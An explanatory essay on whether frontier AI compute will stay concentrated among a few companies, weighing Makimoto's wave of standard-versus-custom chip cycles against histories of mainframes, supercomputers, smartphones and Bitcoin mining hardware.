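# Forecasting whether frontier AI compute stays centralized from semiconductor customization cycles

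## What is being forecast

The forecast is about whether a few companies will continue to control most frontier compute, or whether the most capable AI models will come to run on machines controlled by many different people and organizations. Frontier compute is the computing power used to train and run those models. Computing power is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. The most capable models need so much of it that their developers use data centers with tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, and a handful of companies control most of this capacity.

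The history of the chip industry is one possible guide to whether frontier AI compute will stay centralized. For about sixty years chipmakers have swung between standard chips that anyone can buy and custom chips for one use or one customer, a pattern called the customization cycle, or Makimoto's wave. AI has renewed the competition between the two. Nvidia sells its processors on the open market, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft commission chips of their own. Even if custom chips are gaining ground and only the richest companies can pay for them, it doesn't necessarily follow that the most capable AI will stay with those companies, partly because "custom" and "centralized" can each mean several things.

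### Chips, training and the H100-equivalent

The central processing unit (CPU) is the general-purpose chip in an ordinary computer. It can handle every kind of calculation, but it does most of them more slowly than a dedicated circuit could. The graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units working in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and they are now the most common AI chips because a neural network consists of an enormous number of identical, predictable calculations that can be done at the same time. According to Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock frequency but performs roughly a hundred times as many calculations per cycle.

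A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the user can reconfigure after manufacture. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is designed for one kind of task, and its circuits can't be changed once it is made. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), which does the arithmetic of neural networks, is the best-known ASIC for AI.

Training makes a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, on large amounts of data. Inference is the running of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. In 2020 CSET's *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, matched GPUs mostly to training, FPGAs mostly to inference, and ASICs to either. For GPUs that matching has broken down. OpenAI relies predominantly on Nvidia's, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between inference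 on one side and research and training on the other, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how much compute exists and who has it.)

Adding up such different chips requires a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 GPU. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates it by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic common in AI, by the H100's rate of 1,979 trillion per second. Amazon's Trainium2 chip, at 1,299 trillion, comes to about 0.66 H100-equivalents, and Google's seventh-generation TPU comes to about 2.3. The unit compares peak specifications and ignores memory and the connections between chips, so a fleet may deliver less in practice than its H100-equivalent total implies.

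### Specialized is one thing, in-house another

People often conflate two distinctions when discussing custom chips. Whether a chip is general-purpose or specialized concerns what it can do, while whether it is merchant or in-house concerns who can buy it. A merchant chip is for sale to anyone, but a company commissions an in-house chip for its own data centers, and others can at most rent it.

How specialized a chip is depends on what it is compared with. Thompson and Spanuth compare chips with the CPU, so they call the GPU the most common type of *specialized* processor. People in the AI industry usually treat the GPU as the flexible, standard option and the TPU as the specialized one. When heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* compared Microsoft's in-house AI chip, Maia 200, with the HC1 from the startup Taalas, it classed Maia as general-purpose because Maia can run many AI models.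 The HC1 runs only Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024. Taalas has largely hardwired the model into the chip, and it describes its approach as "tailoring silicon to each model".

| Chip | What it can do | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Parallel calculation of many kinds, in AI and outside it | Any buyer, within the limits of supply and export rules |
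| FPGA | Whatever circuit its user loads onto it | Any buyer |
| Google TPU | Neural-network arithmetic, for many different models | Anyone, by renting from Google; a few selected customers, by purchase |
| Taalas HC1 | One model | Outside customers, since a startup has no large data centers of its own to fill |

The TPU's corner of the table matters most for the forecast, and it is changing. For years Google only rented out TPUs through its cloud service, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts, but it now wants to sell them outright and hopes to take up to a tenth of Nvidia's data center revenue within a few years. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Google would begin delivering TPUs to "a select group of customers" in their own data centers. Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026) quotes this remark and reports that the investment firm Blackstone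 is putting $5 billion into a joint venture to bring 500 megawatts of TPU capacity online in 2027. The customer base is still narrow. Google had talked to several smaller cloud companies about hosting TPUs, but The Information reports that most of those talks failed. The deal that was completed served a single developer, Anthropic.

The TPU is still mostly an in-house chip, though its merchant side is growing, and Google didn't have to make it less specialized for that to happen. How specialized a chip is can therefore vary independently of whether it is in-house or merchant. A swing toward specialized chips would concentrate AI only if those chips also stayed in-house, or if their owners rented them out on terms that shut others out.

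### Five meanings of "centralized"

The word can describe who designs AI chips, who manufactures them, who owns them, who uses them, or at how many sites they stand.

Customization makes the design stage less centralized, whatever its effect on later stages, because every company that commissions its own chip adds a designer. For example, The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its 'Jalapeño' AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* describes plans to put about 300 megawatts of OpenAI-designed chips in a building that OpenAI would lease from a company SoftBank controls.

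The number of chip designers barely affects how concentrated manufacturing is, because nearly all designers use the same suppliers. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats this concentration as one of the defining facts about AI hardware. The memory that sits beside the processor comes mainly from Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, has blamed part of the compute shortage on "a few suppliers of a few key components" (quoted in The Next Web, *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*, 2026).

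Ownership here means possession of the chips. Epoch AI credits capacity to the cloud company that supplies it, not the lab that rents it, and uses the word "own" informally, since a developer or outside investors may hold a stake in the same data center. Possession matters because the holder can deny others access to the chips. Sastry and colleagues observe that, most crudely, the holder can disconnect them from the network or the power supply.

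A company uses chips if it decides what they compute. When Microsoft or Amazon runs a developer's model for its own cloud customers, either the cloud provider or the developer could reasonably count as the user. Epoch AI thinks this choice changes its estimates by roughly 10 to 25%.

Sites are physical places. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are close together, as a rule of thumb less than 10 kilometers apart. A company with thirty data centers is centralized by ownership but dispersed by site, and this matters to anyone who has to inspect them.

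Measuring compute by use and by ownership gives very different results for OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google and CoreWeave owned virtually all of them. Anthropic's accounts also show a heavy reliance on leasing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), which draws on the prospectus for the company's stock offering, reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

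A company that rents compute is exposed to its suppliers' priorities. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it and also rent it compute, could "prioritize their own compute needs". To reduce this risk, Anthropic plans to lease chips and place them in dedicated facilities that partners run, through a program called Anthropic Direct. That would give it more control over the hardware, though someone else would still own it.

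Google's compute is far more concentrated in ownership than in use. Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but divides it among DeepMind, its search and advertising products, and outside renters, including Anthropic. The user of compute can also change while its designer, manufacturer, owner and location stay the same. For example, the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, filled its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents for its own models, then agreed in 2026 to rent all of it to Anthropic, a rival, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

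### Four links from chip cycles to control points

Customization changes who designs chips, but the forecast is mainly about who uses them and where. Connecting the two takes a chain of four claims, each from a separate literature, and no published work appears to argue for all four. The uncertainties also compound. If each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, for example, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

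The first step in the forecast is to identify where the industry is in the cycle between standard and custom chips. For this to work, the swings would have to be regular enough to show the industry's current position and next direction, and AI chips would have to follow the same pattern as earlier chips. Thompson and Spanuth suggest a mechanism that does not depend on regular timing. While general-purpose processors improve quickly, buyers do better to wait for the next one. When improvement slows, a specialized design keeps its lead long enough to recover its cost. On that view, a forecaster should track how fast standard chips are improving rather than how many years have passed since the last swing.

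Designing a custom chip and preparing to manufacture it costs the same whether the customer wants a thousand or a million, which favors companies that can spread the cost over the most chips. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Alibaba were among the first to invest in specialized processors, as Thompson and Spanuth would expect of companies with such high demand. For customization to keep compute centralized, the break-even volume, the number of chips at which a custom design becomes cheaper than buying merchant chips, has to be out of reach for smaller developers, and they must have no way around it. Thompson and Spanuth list an inability to coordinate demand among the reasons some users get left behind, which implies that users who could pool their orders might not be. They also expect many people to adapt their software to specialized chips that somebody else designed, as AI researchers once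 did with GPUs.

The step that looks weakest is the inference from who has custom chips to where capable AI runs. It requires that custom chips give their owners an advantage that models on merchant chips cannot match, and that the owners keep this advantage to themselves. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, already fits this badly. It trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs (Anthropic, 2026), so the same frontier model depends on both merchant chips and its competitors' in-house chips. However, Anthropic told investors that the software for distributing work across these chips took years of significant investment, which a small developer could not easily copy.

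AI could also stay centralized after a break at this point. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of near-term AI development, models the owners and users of compute separately and projects that use will concentrate in the leading AI companies. It starts from bottlenecks in chip supply and does not rely on customization cycles. Centralization may have causes that the cycle does not affect, in which case predicting the cycle correctly would add little to a forecast of centralization.

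The last link is between where capable AI runs and which control points remain. A control point is a place in the making or use of AI where a government or company can observe, limit or stop it, such as a cloud company that can refuse a customer. The link holds only for control points that depend on who runs the models. Some do not, because there would still be few foundries and memory makers however many companies bought the chips. The answer matters for safety policy because, as Sastry and colleagues argue, chips are physical objects that authorities can detect, count and withhold, whereas anyone can easily copy data, algorithms and trained models. The same researchers concede that detection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many data centers or weaker chips. Rules that rely on watching a few very large sites would then miss some of the training they target.

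## Makimoto's wave and its record

Most accounts of the cycle between standard and custom chips go back to Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer who joined the Japanese electronics company Hitachi in 1959 and later ran its chip division. The memory market collapsed in 1985, the Hitachi factory he managed was in deficit, and in February 1987 the company moved him to a lesser one. Makimoto recalls in his essay *Makimoto's Wave* (2006–08) that he then began to ask why the chip market fluctuated so violently. He concluded that the industry had been switching between standard and custom products about every ten years, and he drew the pattern as a sine curve.

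Tsugio Makimoto at first only talked about his theory, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Tsugio Makimoto* (2009). David Manners, a journalist at the British trade paper Electronics Weekly, then interviewed him, published the theory on the front page in January 1991 and named it Makimoto's wave. That version covered 1957 to 2007. *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013), an article in the professional magazine IEEE Computer, gives the fullest account of the theory and extends the curve to 2027.

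### Six decades

Makimoto treats the ten years after the invention of the transistor in 1947 as an incubation period. Mass production began around 1957, and manufacturers made transistors interchangeable between companies, as vacuum tubes already were. Many of these manufacturers also made tubes. He counts 1957–67 as a decade of standardization.

From 1967 to 1977 the industry moved to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. A larger chip was more likely to contain a defect, so designers made each circuit as small as its one job allowed, which required custom design. Pocket calculators were the main market. At the peak, Hitachi had more than 20 customers for calculator chips. Nearly all had their own designs because calculator makers kept changing small features.

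The microprocessor, which Intel introduced in 1971, shifted the industry from custom to standard chips in 1977–87. The same chip could do different jobs by running different software. Each product left some of the chip's circuitry idle, so the chip cost more per unit than a custom design, but the buyer no longer had to pay for a design or wait for one. Memory chips also became standard products in those years.

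Custom chips returned in 1987–97 as ASICs. LSI Logic sold gate arrays, which it manufactured in advance except for the final wiring, then wired to the customer's design. VLSI Technology assembled chips from a library of ready-made circuit blocks. Both methods made custom design much easier, and the resulting chips ran faster and used less power than a microprocessor.

For 1997–2007, Makimoto cites chips that users could program after manufacture, namely FPGAs and those microcontrollers (small processors that run appliances and other devices) that customers could load with their own software. He describes such chips as "standardized in manufacturing but customized in application" and counts them as standard. He assigns 2007–17 to customization again, citing systems-on-chip, which put most of a device's electronics on a single chip, and systems-in-package, which join several chips in one module.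 His best example is Apple, which designed the A5 and A6 processors for its own phones and tablets.

Makimoto dated the turns by market milestones, but he didn't use the same kind of milestone throughout. In his 1991 talk *Structural Change of the Semiconductor Industry from 1957 to 2007*, the standard era starts in 1977 because sales of memories and microprocessors reached $1 billion, and the ASIC era starts in 1987 because ASICs outsold standard logic chips. *The Hot Decade of Field Programmable Technologies* dates the 1997 turn to when FPGAs outsold gate arrays. The 1977 milestone is a sales threshold, while the later two depend on which rival product he chose for comparison. Using one test for all three might have put the turns in different years.

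### The pendulum

Makimoto explains the alternation between custom and standard chips by comparing the industry to a pendulum. Custom chips are better at providing high performance, low power use, a low price per chip and a product unlike competitors'. Standard chips provide a low initial cost, an early launch and the freedom to change the product later. Customers want all of these, so the longer the industry favors one type, the more the unmet demands build up.

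A new technology usually starts the swing. The microprocessor shows the sequence:

1. By the mid-1970s customers were paying for so many separate designs that cost and delay had become the main complaint.
2. The microprocessor met that complaint by moving customization from circuits into software.
3. Once competitors were all building on the same few processors, they found it hard to stand out, and they wanted more speed and less power than a general-purpose chip could give.
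4. Design automation, meaning software that does much of the work of laying out a circuit, together with gate arrays, then made custom design affordable enough to satisfy them.
5. Customization in turn brought back high design costs and slow launches, and field-programmable chips were the next answer.

Chipmakers' own troubles also drive the swings between standard and custom chips. Many companies can make the same standard part, and when they all expand at once, its price collapses. This happened in 1985 to DRAM, the main working memory of computers, and Intel left the DRAM business. Makers of custom chips have steadier customers, but they cannot make any one product in large quantities, so their factories run less efficiently. The cost of masks, the stencils factories use to print circuits, also plays a part. *The Hot Decade* describes mask costs rising with chip complexity while the number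 of chips sold per design falls, both of which raise the tooling cost per chip.

Nothing in Makimoto's model requires a swing to last ten years. A real pendulum's period depends on its length, but Makimoto gives no equation and names no factor that would set the period of a swing. The closest candidate in his history is the delay between an invention and its mass use, which was about ten years for the transistor, nine for the integrated circuit, six for the microprocessor and ten for the gate array. If that delay determines the length of a swing, swings should vary in length too.

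### The forecast for 2017–27

Makimoto expected 2017–27 to be a standardizing decade. He argued in 2013 that chips would hold so many transistors that a custom design would no longer make sense for many applications. Companies would instead sell flexible chips that combined processors, signal processors and FPGA circuitry for a wide range of uses. Buyers would accept some idle circuitry because a custom design would cost more. He called this "Highly Flexible Super Integration" and took his example from Altera, a maker of FPGAs. He also expected help from new kinds of memory that keep their data without power, which he thought could replace both DRAM and flash storage and even form logic circuits.

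With about a year of the decade left, AI computing does not run on the products Makimoto described. AI chips still use DRAM, stacked as high-bandwidth memory, and the *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025) finds that Nvidia's GPUs, rather than hybrids of processor and FPGA, have supplied much of the computing capability in data centers. The survey also describes a change that favors flexible chips. Before large generative models, AI chips concentrated on matrix-matrix multiplication, but the newer models rely more on matrix-vector multiplication and need faster memory. A chip designed too narrowly for the older workload would have run the newer models poorly.

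Custom chips nevertheless spread throughout the decade. A summary of Semiconductor Engineering's *The Other Side Of Makimoto's Wave* (2019) reported a "huge resurgence" of custom hardware, two years into what should have been a standard era. In 2025 a TechSpot columnist identified over 100 companies developing their own chips, for phones, cars and Wi-Fi equipment as well as data centers. Asia Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all turned to their own chips within a few weeks of each other. According to IBM's *The great AI chip rush*, OpenAI had already unveiled Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom, while Anthropic was reportedly still exploring its options.

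Whether Makimoto was right depends on whether GPUs count as general-purpose or specialized chips. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) refers to "general-purpose GPUs" and contrasts them with inference chips whose functions are hard-coded. The survey *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) lists GPUs as domain-specific accelerators, along with neural network processors, and Thompson and Spanuth also call GPUs specialized.

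| | GPU counted as standard | GPU counted as specialized |
|---|---|---|
| Closest earlier product | The microprocessor: one programmable chip for every buyer | The ASIC: a chip for one kind of work |
| Direction of AI chips, 2017–27 | Standardizing, with custom chips gaining | Customizing, since GPUs and in-house chips both moved work off the general-purpose CPU |
| Makimoto's forecast | Right about the direction | Wrong |
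| The alternation | Intact | Broken, with two custom decades in a row |

Makimoto's papers don't settle whether a GPU is a standard or a custom chip. Like the microprocessor, his model of a standard chip, a GPU is available to anyone, and software determines what it does. But he also discusses Qualcomm's phone processors, which many manufacturers buy for a single market, as part of the customizing decade 2007–17. Nvidia's chips for AI data centers are also sold to many buyers for a single market. The ambiguity arises because he puts specialization and availability to buyers on a single scale. That worked for a 1970 calculator chip, which was both specialized and made for one customer, but it fails for a GPU that is specialized for AI and sold to many customers.

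Makimoto's Japanese commentary on the 2013 article makes the test harder still. The height of the wave, he writes, is closer to the growth rate of a new kind of product before its sales level off than to the size of a market. He warns that readers often confuse the two and conclude that each product fades away after ten years, but older kinds continue alongside new ones, as microprocessors and memories did after 1987. On that reading, the fact that GPUs do most AI computing counts for less, because GPUs predate the decade and in-house AI chips are the newer type. One can answer that the use of GPUs in AI data centers was itself a new market. Either way, under the classification most favorable to it, the forecast gets the direction right but the products wrong.

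Makimoto himself has been cautious about the idea. In a later comment in *Makimoto Library*, an online collection of his writings, he lists it among his forecasts and promises to "continue to watch closely" how it develops in the market.

### What the rule implies for 2027–37

The published wave ends in 2027. Continuing its ten-year pattern would make 2027–37 a decade of customization, and some signs fit this. Gate arrays reached the market in 1977, at the start of a decade of standardization, and took ten years to outsell standard logic. The in-house AI chips of the past few years could be at the same stage, with their main growth still to come.

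Other ways of dating the cycle point in the opposite direction. *Makimoto's Wave Revisited for Multicore SoC Design* (Wingard, 2014), by the then chief technology officer of the chip design company Sonics, describes the wave as off its normal frequency, with the industry stuck in the standard phase from the mid-1990s until about 2010, then swinging to customization with Apple's A4 processor. If the custom phase lasted as long as that standard phase, it would end around 2025. TechSpot's columnist, without relying on a fixed period, also suggested in 2025 that custom silicon might be near its peak. If so, merchant chips would gain ground in 2027–37.

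The rule therefore predicts a custom decade if the calendar is right, but a standard decade if Wingard's dates are right. It also predicts a standard decade if the GPU counts as specialized and the next swing reverses the last. This is a serious weakness in a forecasting tool, because the forecast depends on choices that the theory leaves open.

### How much the record is worth

Six half-cycles are a small sample, and most of them did not test the wave's ability to predict. Three were over before Makimoto drew the curve in 1987, so it was bound to fit them. The fourth had begun, since LSI Logic was already in business and, by Makimoto's own account, the ASIC was just starting when he had the idea. TechInsights' *A History of Chiplets* credits the wave with accurately predicting the progression from the standard parts of the 1950s to the ASICs of the late 1980s, but most of that progression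 came before the prediction.

That leaves 1997–2007 and 2007–17 as forecasts that events could have contradicted, plus the disputed current decade. If each decade were equally likely to go either way, a guesser would get both right a quarter of the time. Semiconductor Engineering's encyclopedia entry *Makimoto's Wave* disputes that these two forecasts came out right, objecting that FPGAs mattered in some markets but never became mainstream. It adds that a system-on-chip contains only a small amount of custom logic around general-purpose processors, and concludes that the standard era had lasted for some time. Makimoto could reply that the wave tracks growth rather than dominance, but that would make it much harder to refute, because something new is nearly always growing on both the standard and custom sides.

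The suspicion that Makimoto adjusted his labels afterwards is partly fair. In the 2006–08 essay he expected the future to be "no longer a simple cycle change as in the past", with standard and custom products growing side by side. The custom products he named were structured ASICs (a cheaper relative of the gate array, with few customer-specific layers), chips made without masks, and new packaging methods. By 2013 he had returned to the simple alternation, with Apple's processors as the leading example. However, he did not invent the main label afterwards. eWeek reported a talk from his time at Sony in which he named systems-on-chip and systems-in-package for the half-cycle starting in 2007, before that half-cycle began. But he was describing *programmable* systems-on-chip, which fit poorly with a custom decade.

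Makimoto's slides from 1991 include a theory, then common in the industry, that chip sales peaked in Olympic years because consumers bought televisions for the Games. Like Makimoto's wave, this "Olympic theory" had a plausible mechanism and a run of matching dates. The pattern nearly held through the 1992 Barcelona Olympics, but 1996 and 2008 were among the worst years the industry had known, and Makimoto noted in 2018 that the theory had disappeared.

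The swings toward standardization and customization may also be unequal. For decades, shrinking transistors hid the inefficiency of general-purpose chips. *A Hardware Co-design Workflow for Scientific Instruments at the Edge* (2021) argues that this, together with the wealth of software for standard processors, delayed the need for custom hardware. That would explain Wingard's long stall. It also fits Thompson and Spanuth's proposal that buyers turn to specialized chips when standard ones improve slowly. If the slowdown lasts, the pull toward customization will too, and the industry may not swing back to standard chips after ten years.

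The best defense of Makimoto's wave drops the ten-year period and keeps the forces behind it, which are easy to find in AI. Design cost and delay still count against custom chips, changes in how models work still favor flexible ones, and the largest buyers still want lower power use and a lower price per chip. TechSpot's columnist calls the case for custom silicon "an economic choice, not a technical one" and attributes the trend mainly to two decades of consolidation among chipmakers. Consolidation is missing from Makimoto's lists of forces, but it gives customers another reason to design their own chips because it leaves them fewer suppliers to choose from.

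This defense leaves the theory without a period, so it can predict which way developments such as cheaper design tools or a change in the dominant kind of model would push the industry, but not when the industry will turn. The theory also no longer describes a single pendulum, because the same forces affect buyers differently. For a company with enormous, steady demand, the design cost matters little, and performance, power and unit cost decide the choice. The US Department of Energy's X-ray detectors and similar instruments are at the other extreme, needing anywhere from one chip to a few hundred. *A Hardware Co-design Workflow* notes that vendors have little commercial reason to supply them. Large buyers can therefore move to custom chips in the same year that small buyers stay with standard ones.

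That split matters more for the centralization of AI than the date of the next swing, because it determines who still buys the chips available to everyone. Makimoto's own history is more hopeful. He credits successive generations of chips, both custom and standard, with spreading computing from states to companies and then to individuals.

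## Whether specialized chips concentrated computing in the past

Makimoto arranges the history of computers by who could afford one and ties each step to a new component. ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, contained some 18,000 vacuum tubes and cost about $500,000, so only a wealthy state could buy one. Transistors made computers affordable for companies, notably with IBM's System/360 of 1964. Integrated circuits led to minicomputers, which a university research group could afford. The microprocessor then led to the personal computer, and the system-on-chip to the small computers that people carry with them.

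Computing spread to new users in both the standardizing and the customizing decades of his ten-year cycle. Computers reached companies in a standardizing decade and research groups in a customizing one. The personal computer came in the next standardizing decade, and the tablet came in a customizing one. Judging by this record, the direction of the cycle does not predict whether computing will spread.

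The match between machines and decades is loose, however. Makimoto's example of a group machine, Digital Equipment's VAX-11, came out in 1977, at the end of the custom decade, and its circuits were standard logic parts. Makimoto also considers who can own any computer, whereas the forecast for AI concerns the most powerful ones. ENIAC was among the fastest machines of its day, but a tablet is not among the fastest today. Mainframes, supercomputers, smartphones and Bitcoin mining give a closer test of whether custom chips concentrate computing.

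### Mainframes and the computer utility

In 1953 the computer scientist Herb Grosch proposed that to do a calculation ten times as cheaply, one must do it a hundred times as fast. The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) writes such claims as C ≈ S^a, where C is a computer's cost, S is its size or speed, and any value of a below 1 means economies of scale. Grosch's law sets a at one half, so speed rises with the square of the money spent. Suppose ten departments each buy a computer with one unit of speed. Together they have ten units, but if they pooled their budgets they could buy one machine with a hundred.

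The evidence for Grosch's law was weaker than its fame suggests. Kenneth Knight collected prices and speeds for computers from 1944 to 1967 and fitted one model to all the years. The Shape of Code finds that this model's exponent is close to Grosch's, but the exponents from models fitted to individual years are not. Later studies had problems with regression methods and noise, and the public data after Knight are too sparse to settle whether the law held.

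Forecasters nevertheless expected computing to become a centralized service. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, an Atlantic article, Greenberger (1964) compared computing to electricity and predicted an "information utility" that customers would reach through terminals in homes, offices and shops. He thought it might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. He also thought that a private industry would probably come under "one or two firms of giant proportions", and that a regulated monopoly might be better. Besides Grosch's law, his argument relied on two features of a utility. It would need an enormous supervisory software system, and having many companies each write one would be wasteful. It would also have to own enough equipment for the busiest hour, because computation cannot be stored.

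For a time the industry moved toward centralized computing. Time-sharing companies let many customers use one large computer from remote terminals. According to *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008), these companies were a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s. The personal computer then made them obsolescent.

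The chip behind the personal computer began as a custom order. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip to run a calculator, and Intel decided to build a processor that software could adapt to any task. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* describes the cycle that followed, in which sales paid for better processors, which attracted more buyers. Processor performance has improved about 400,000-fold since 1971, by one estimate, and more than two billion PCs were in use by 2018.

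The microprocessor moved the economies of scale from the computer to the chip factory. Computing now got cheaper as more identical chips were sold, which benefited small machines as much as large ones. *Economies of scale in computing* found constant returns to scale in the 1980s, meaning that twice the money bought about twice the computing, and noted that this mattered for decisions about centralization. *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the law seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power but not between such groups. That would explain why the law could look sound to someone choosing between two mainframes, yet not give mainframes a cost advantage over microcomputers.

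Chip manufacturing became more concentrated as ownership of computers spread. Of the 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still investing enough to keep up by 2018. Part of Greenberger's forecast also came true, as cloud companies now rent out computing from very large data centers. They built this business mostly on standard processors. The Shape of Code notes that large systems today get economies of scale from bulk discounts and from spreading fixed costs over many machines. Buyers can get both with standard chips, so computing can become centralized without customization.

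### Supercomputers

Supercomputers went from custom chips to standard ones and then partly back. Early machines such as Cray's used specialized processors, many of them vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. These designs lost their appeal while ordinary processors were improving quickly. *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007) describes the single-chip microprocessor as the one technology that determined every class of computer from 1971 on. It predicted clusters of microprocessors with up to a million independent streams of computation by 2010.

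Clusters lowered the cost of entering high-performance computing. A university department could build a modest cluster from the processors used in office computers, whereas only a few specialist companies sold vector machines. The largest systems still belonged to governments, national laboratories and big companies, because a machine with thousands of processors is expensive whatever processors it uses.

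Specialized chips returned to supercomputers as accelerators, mostly GPUs, that work alongside ordinary processors. The timing fits the slowdown in general-purpose chips, whose performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by less than 10% a year after 2008, according to *The Decline of Computers*. If a custom chip delivers ten times as much performance per dollar as a standard one, the standard chip catches up in about six years at 48% a year and in about 24 years at 10%.

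The return to specialized chips did little to change who owned supercomputers. GPUs were sold on the open market and computer gamers had already paid for their development, so anyone who could afford a cluster could add some. The case is only weak evidence about centralization, because a few organizations owned the biggest supercomputers before, during and after the period of standard processors. Neither the switch to standard chips nor the return to specialized ones was enough to change that.

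### Smartphones

The smartphone is the strongest example of custom chips spreading computing. A phone has to do a lot of calculation on a small battery, and a specialized circuit wastes less energy than a general-purpose processor, so phone designers put several such circuits on one system-on-chip. Apple and Samsung used their own designs, while Qualcomm supplied many phone makers. Makimoto reports that Qualcomm rose from sixth to third place among the world's chip companies between 2011 and 2012.

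Makimoto proposes a figure of merit to explain why computers kept getting smaller, defined as processing speed divided by the product of size, cost and power consumption. It grew by a factor of about 1.5 × 10^17 between the Univac 1 of 1951 and a mobile computer of 2006, roughly doubling every year. Because the measure rises by definition when machines become smaller, cheaper or less power-hungry, it describes the trend better than it explains it. But it does capture what phone buyers wanted, and custom chips were a good way to provide it.

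Apple did not sell its processors to other phone makers, but billions of people now own a custom chip because phones containing them are sold to the public. The sale of each phone covers a small part of the design cost. A few companies still design the chips, while ownership of them has become very widely spread. Control is less widely spread, since a phone's maker can restrict which software runs on it.

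Electric motors followed the same path much earlier. Around 1917, when a sewing machine with its own motor cost $35, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a universal home motor for $11.50 that could drive several appliances. *The Decline of Computers* uses the example to show how a general-purpose technology can become specialized when it improves slowly. Homes now contain many motors, each designed for one appliance. Specialization led people to own more motors because manufacturers sold them inside cheap products.

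### Bitcoin mining

In Bitcoin mining, the use of custom chips coincided with a concentration of computing. Bitcoin is a digital currency that records its transactions in a public ledger. "Miners" compete to add the next block of transactions by trying numbers until SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, produces a result (a "hash") below a set target, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Every 2,016 blocks, the software resets the difficulty so that a block takes about ten minutes on average, however many machines are mining.

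More computing therefore does not produce more bitcoins, and a miner's expected income depends on its share of all the hashing in the world. Wang and Liu, in *Exploring Miner Evolution in Bitcoin Network*, call this a zero-sum race and derive the condition for staying in it. A machine that makes H hashes per second on P kilowatts covers its electricity bill only while

H/P > K · ηD/(Rρ)

where η is the price of electricity, D the difficulty, R the reward per block, ρ the price of a bitcoin and K a constant. Difficulty, reward and bitcoin price are the same for everyone. A miner can improve only the efficiency of its chips and the price of its power. When some miners install better chips, the difficulty rises, and machines that were profitable the week before start to lose money.

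That pressure drove miners through four kinds of chip in about four years. Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, traces the sequence. The first miners used the CPUs in their own computers, and a fast six-core Intel model eventually reached 33 million hashes per second. Dividing the power draws in Taylor's account by the hash rates gives the energy that each later kind of chip needed:

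| Chip | Entered mining | Example | Joules per trillion hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 2010 | AMD Radeon HD 7970 | about 300,000 |
| FPGA | 2011 | Board with four Xilinx chips | about 45,000 |
| Early ASIC | 2013 | ASICMiner's USB stick | about 7,600 |
| Later ASIC | by 2017 | Bitmain Antminer S9 | about 98 |

Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) estimates that the industry average had fallen to 28.2 joules by June 2024. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Ridiculous Amount of Energy It Takes to Run Bitcoin*, a modern mining ASIC computes a hash 100 million times as fast as a 2009 CPU, with a millionth of the energy.

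Mining began to move out of the home before custom chips arrived, while miners were still using ordinary retail graphics cards. Enthusiasts connected five GPUs to one cheap motherboard. Each GPU drew about 300 watts, so a large collection needed more power than a house could supply. Taylor describes the most successful operators moving to warehouses with cheap industrial electricity.

The cost of designing a chip also did not keep small players out at first. *Bitcoin and The Age of Bespoke Silicon* (Taylor, 2013) describes how early Bitcoin users organized and financed their own hardware industry. Butterfly Labs took more than $250,000 in advance orders on the first day, while the masks for its chip cost about $500,000. ASICMiner raised roughly $160,000 by selling shares online. Its three founders wanted to stop Butterfly Labs from becoming the only supplier and thereby gaining control of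 the ledger. Avalon sold its first 300 machines for $1,299 each.

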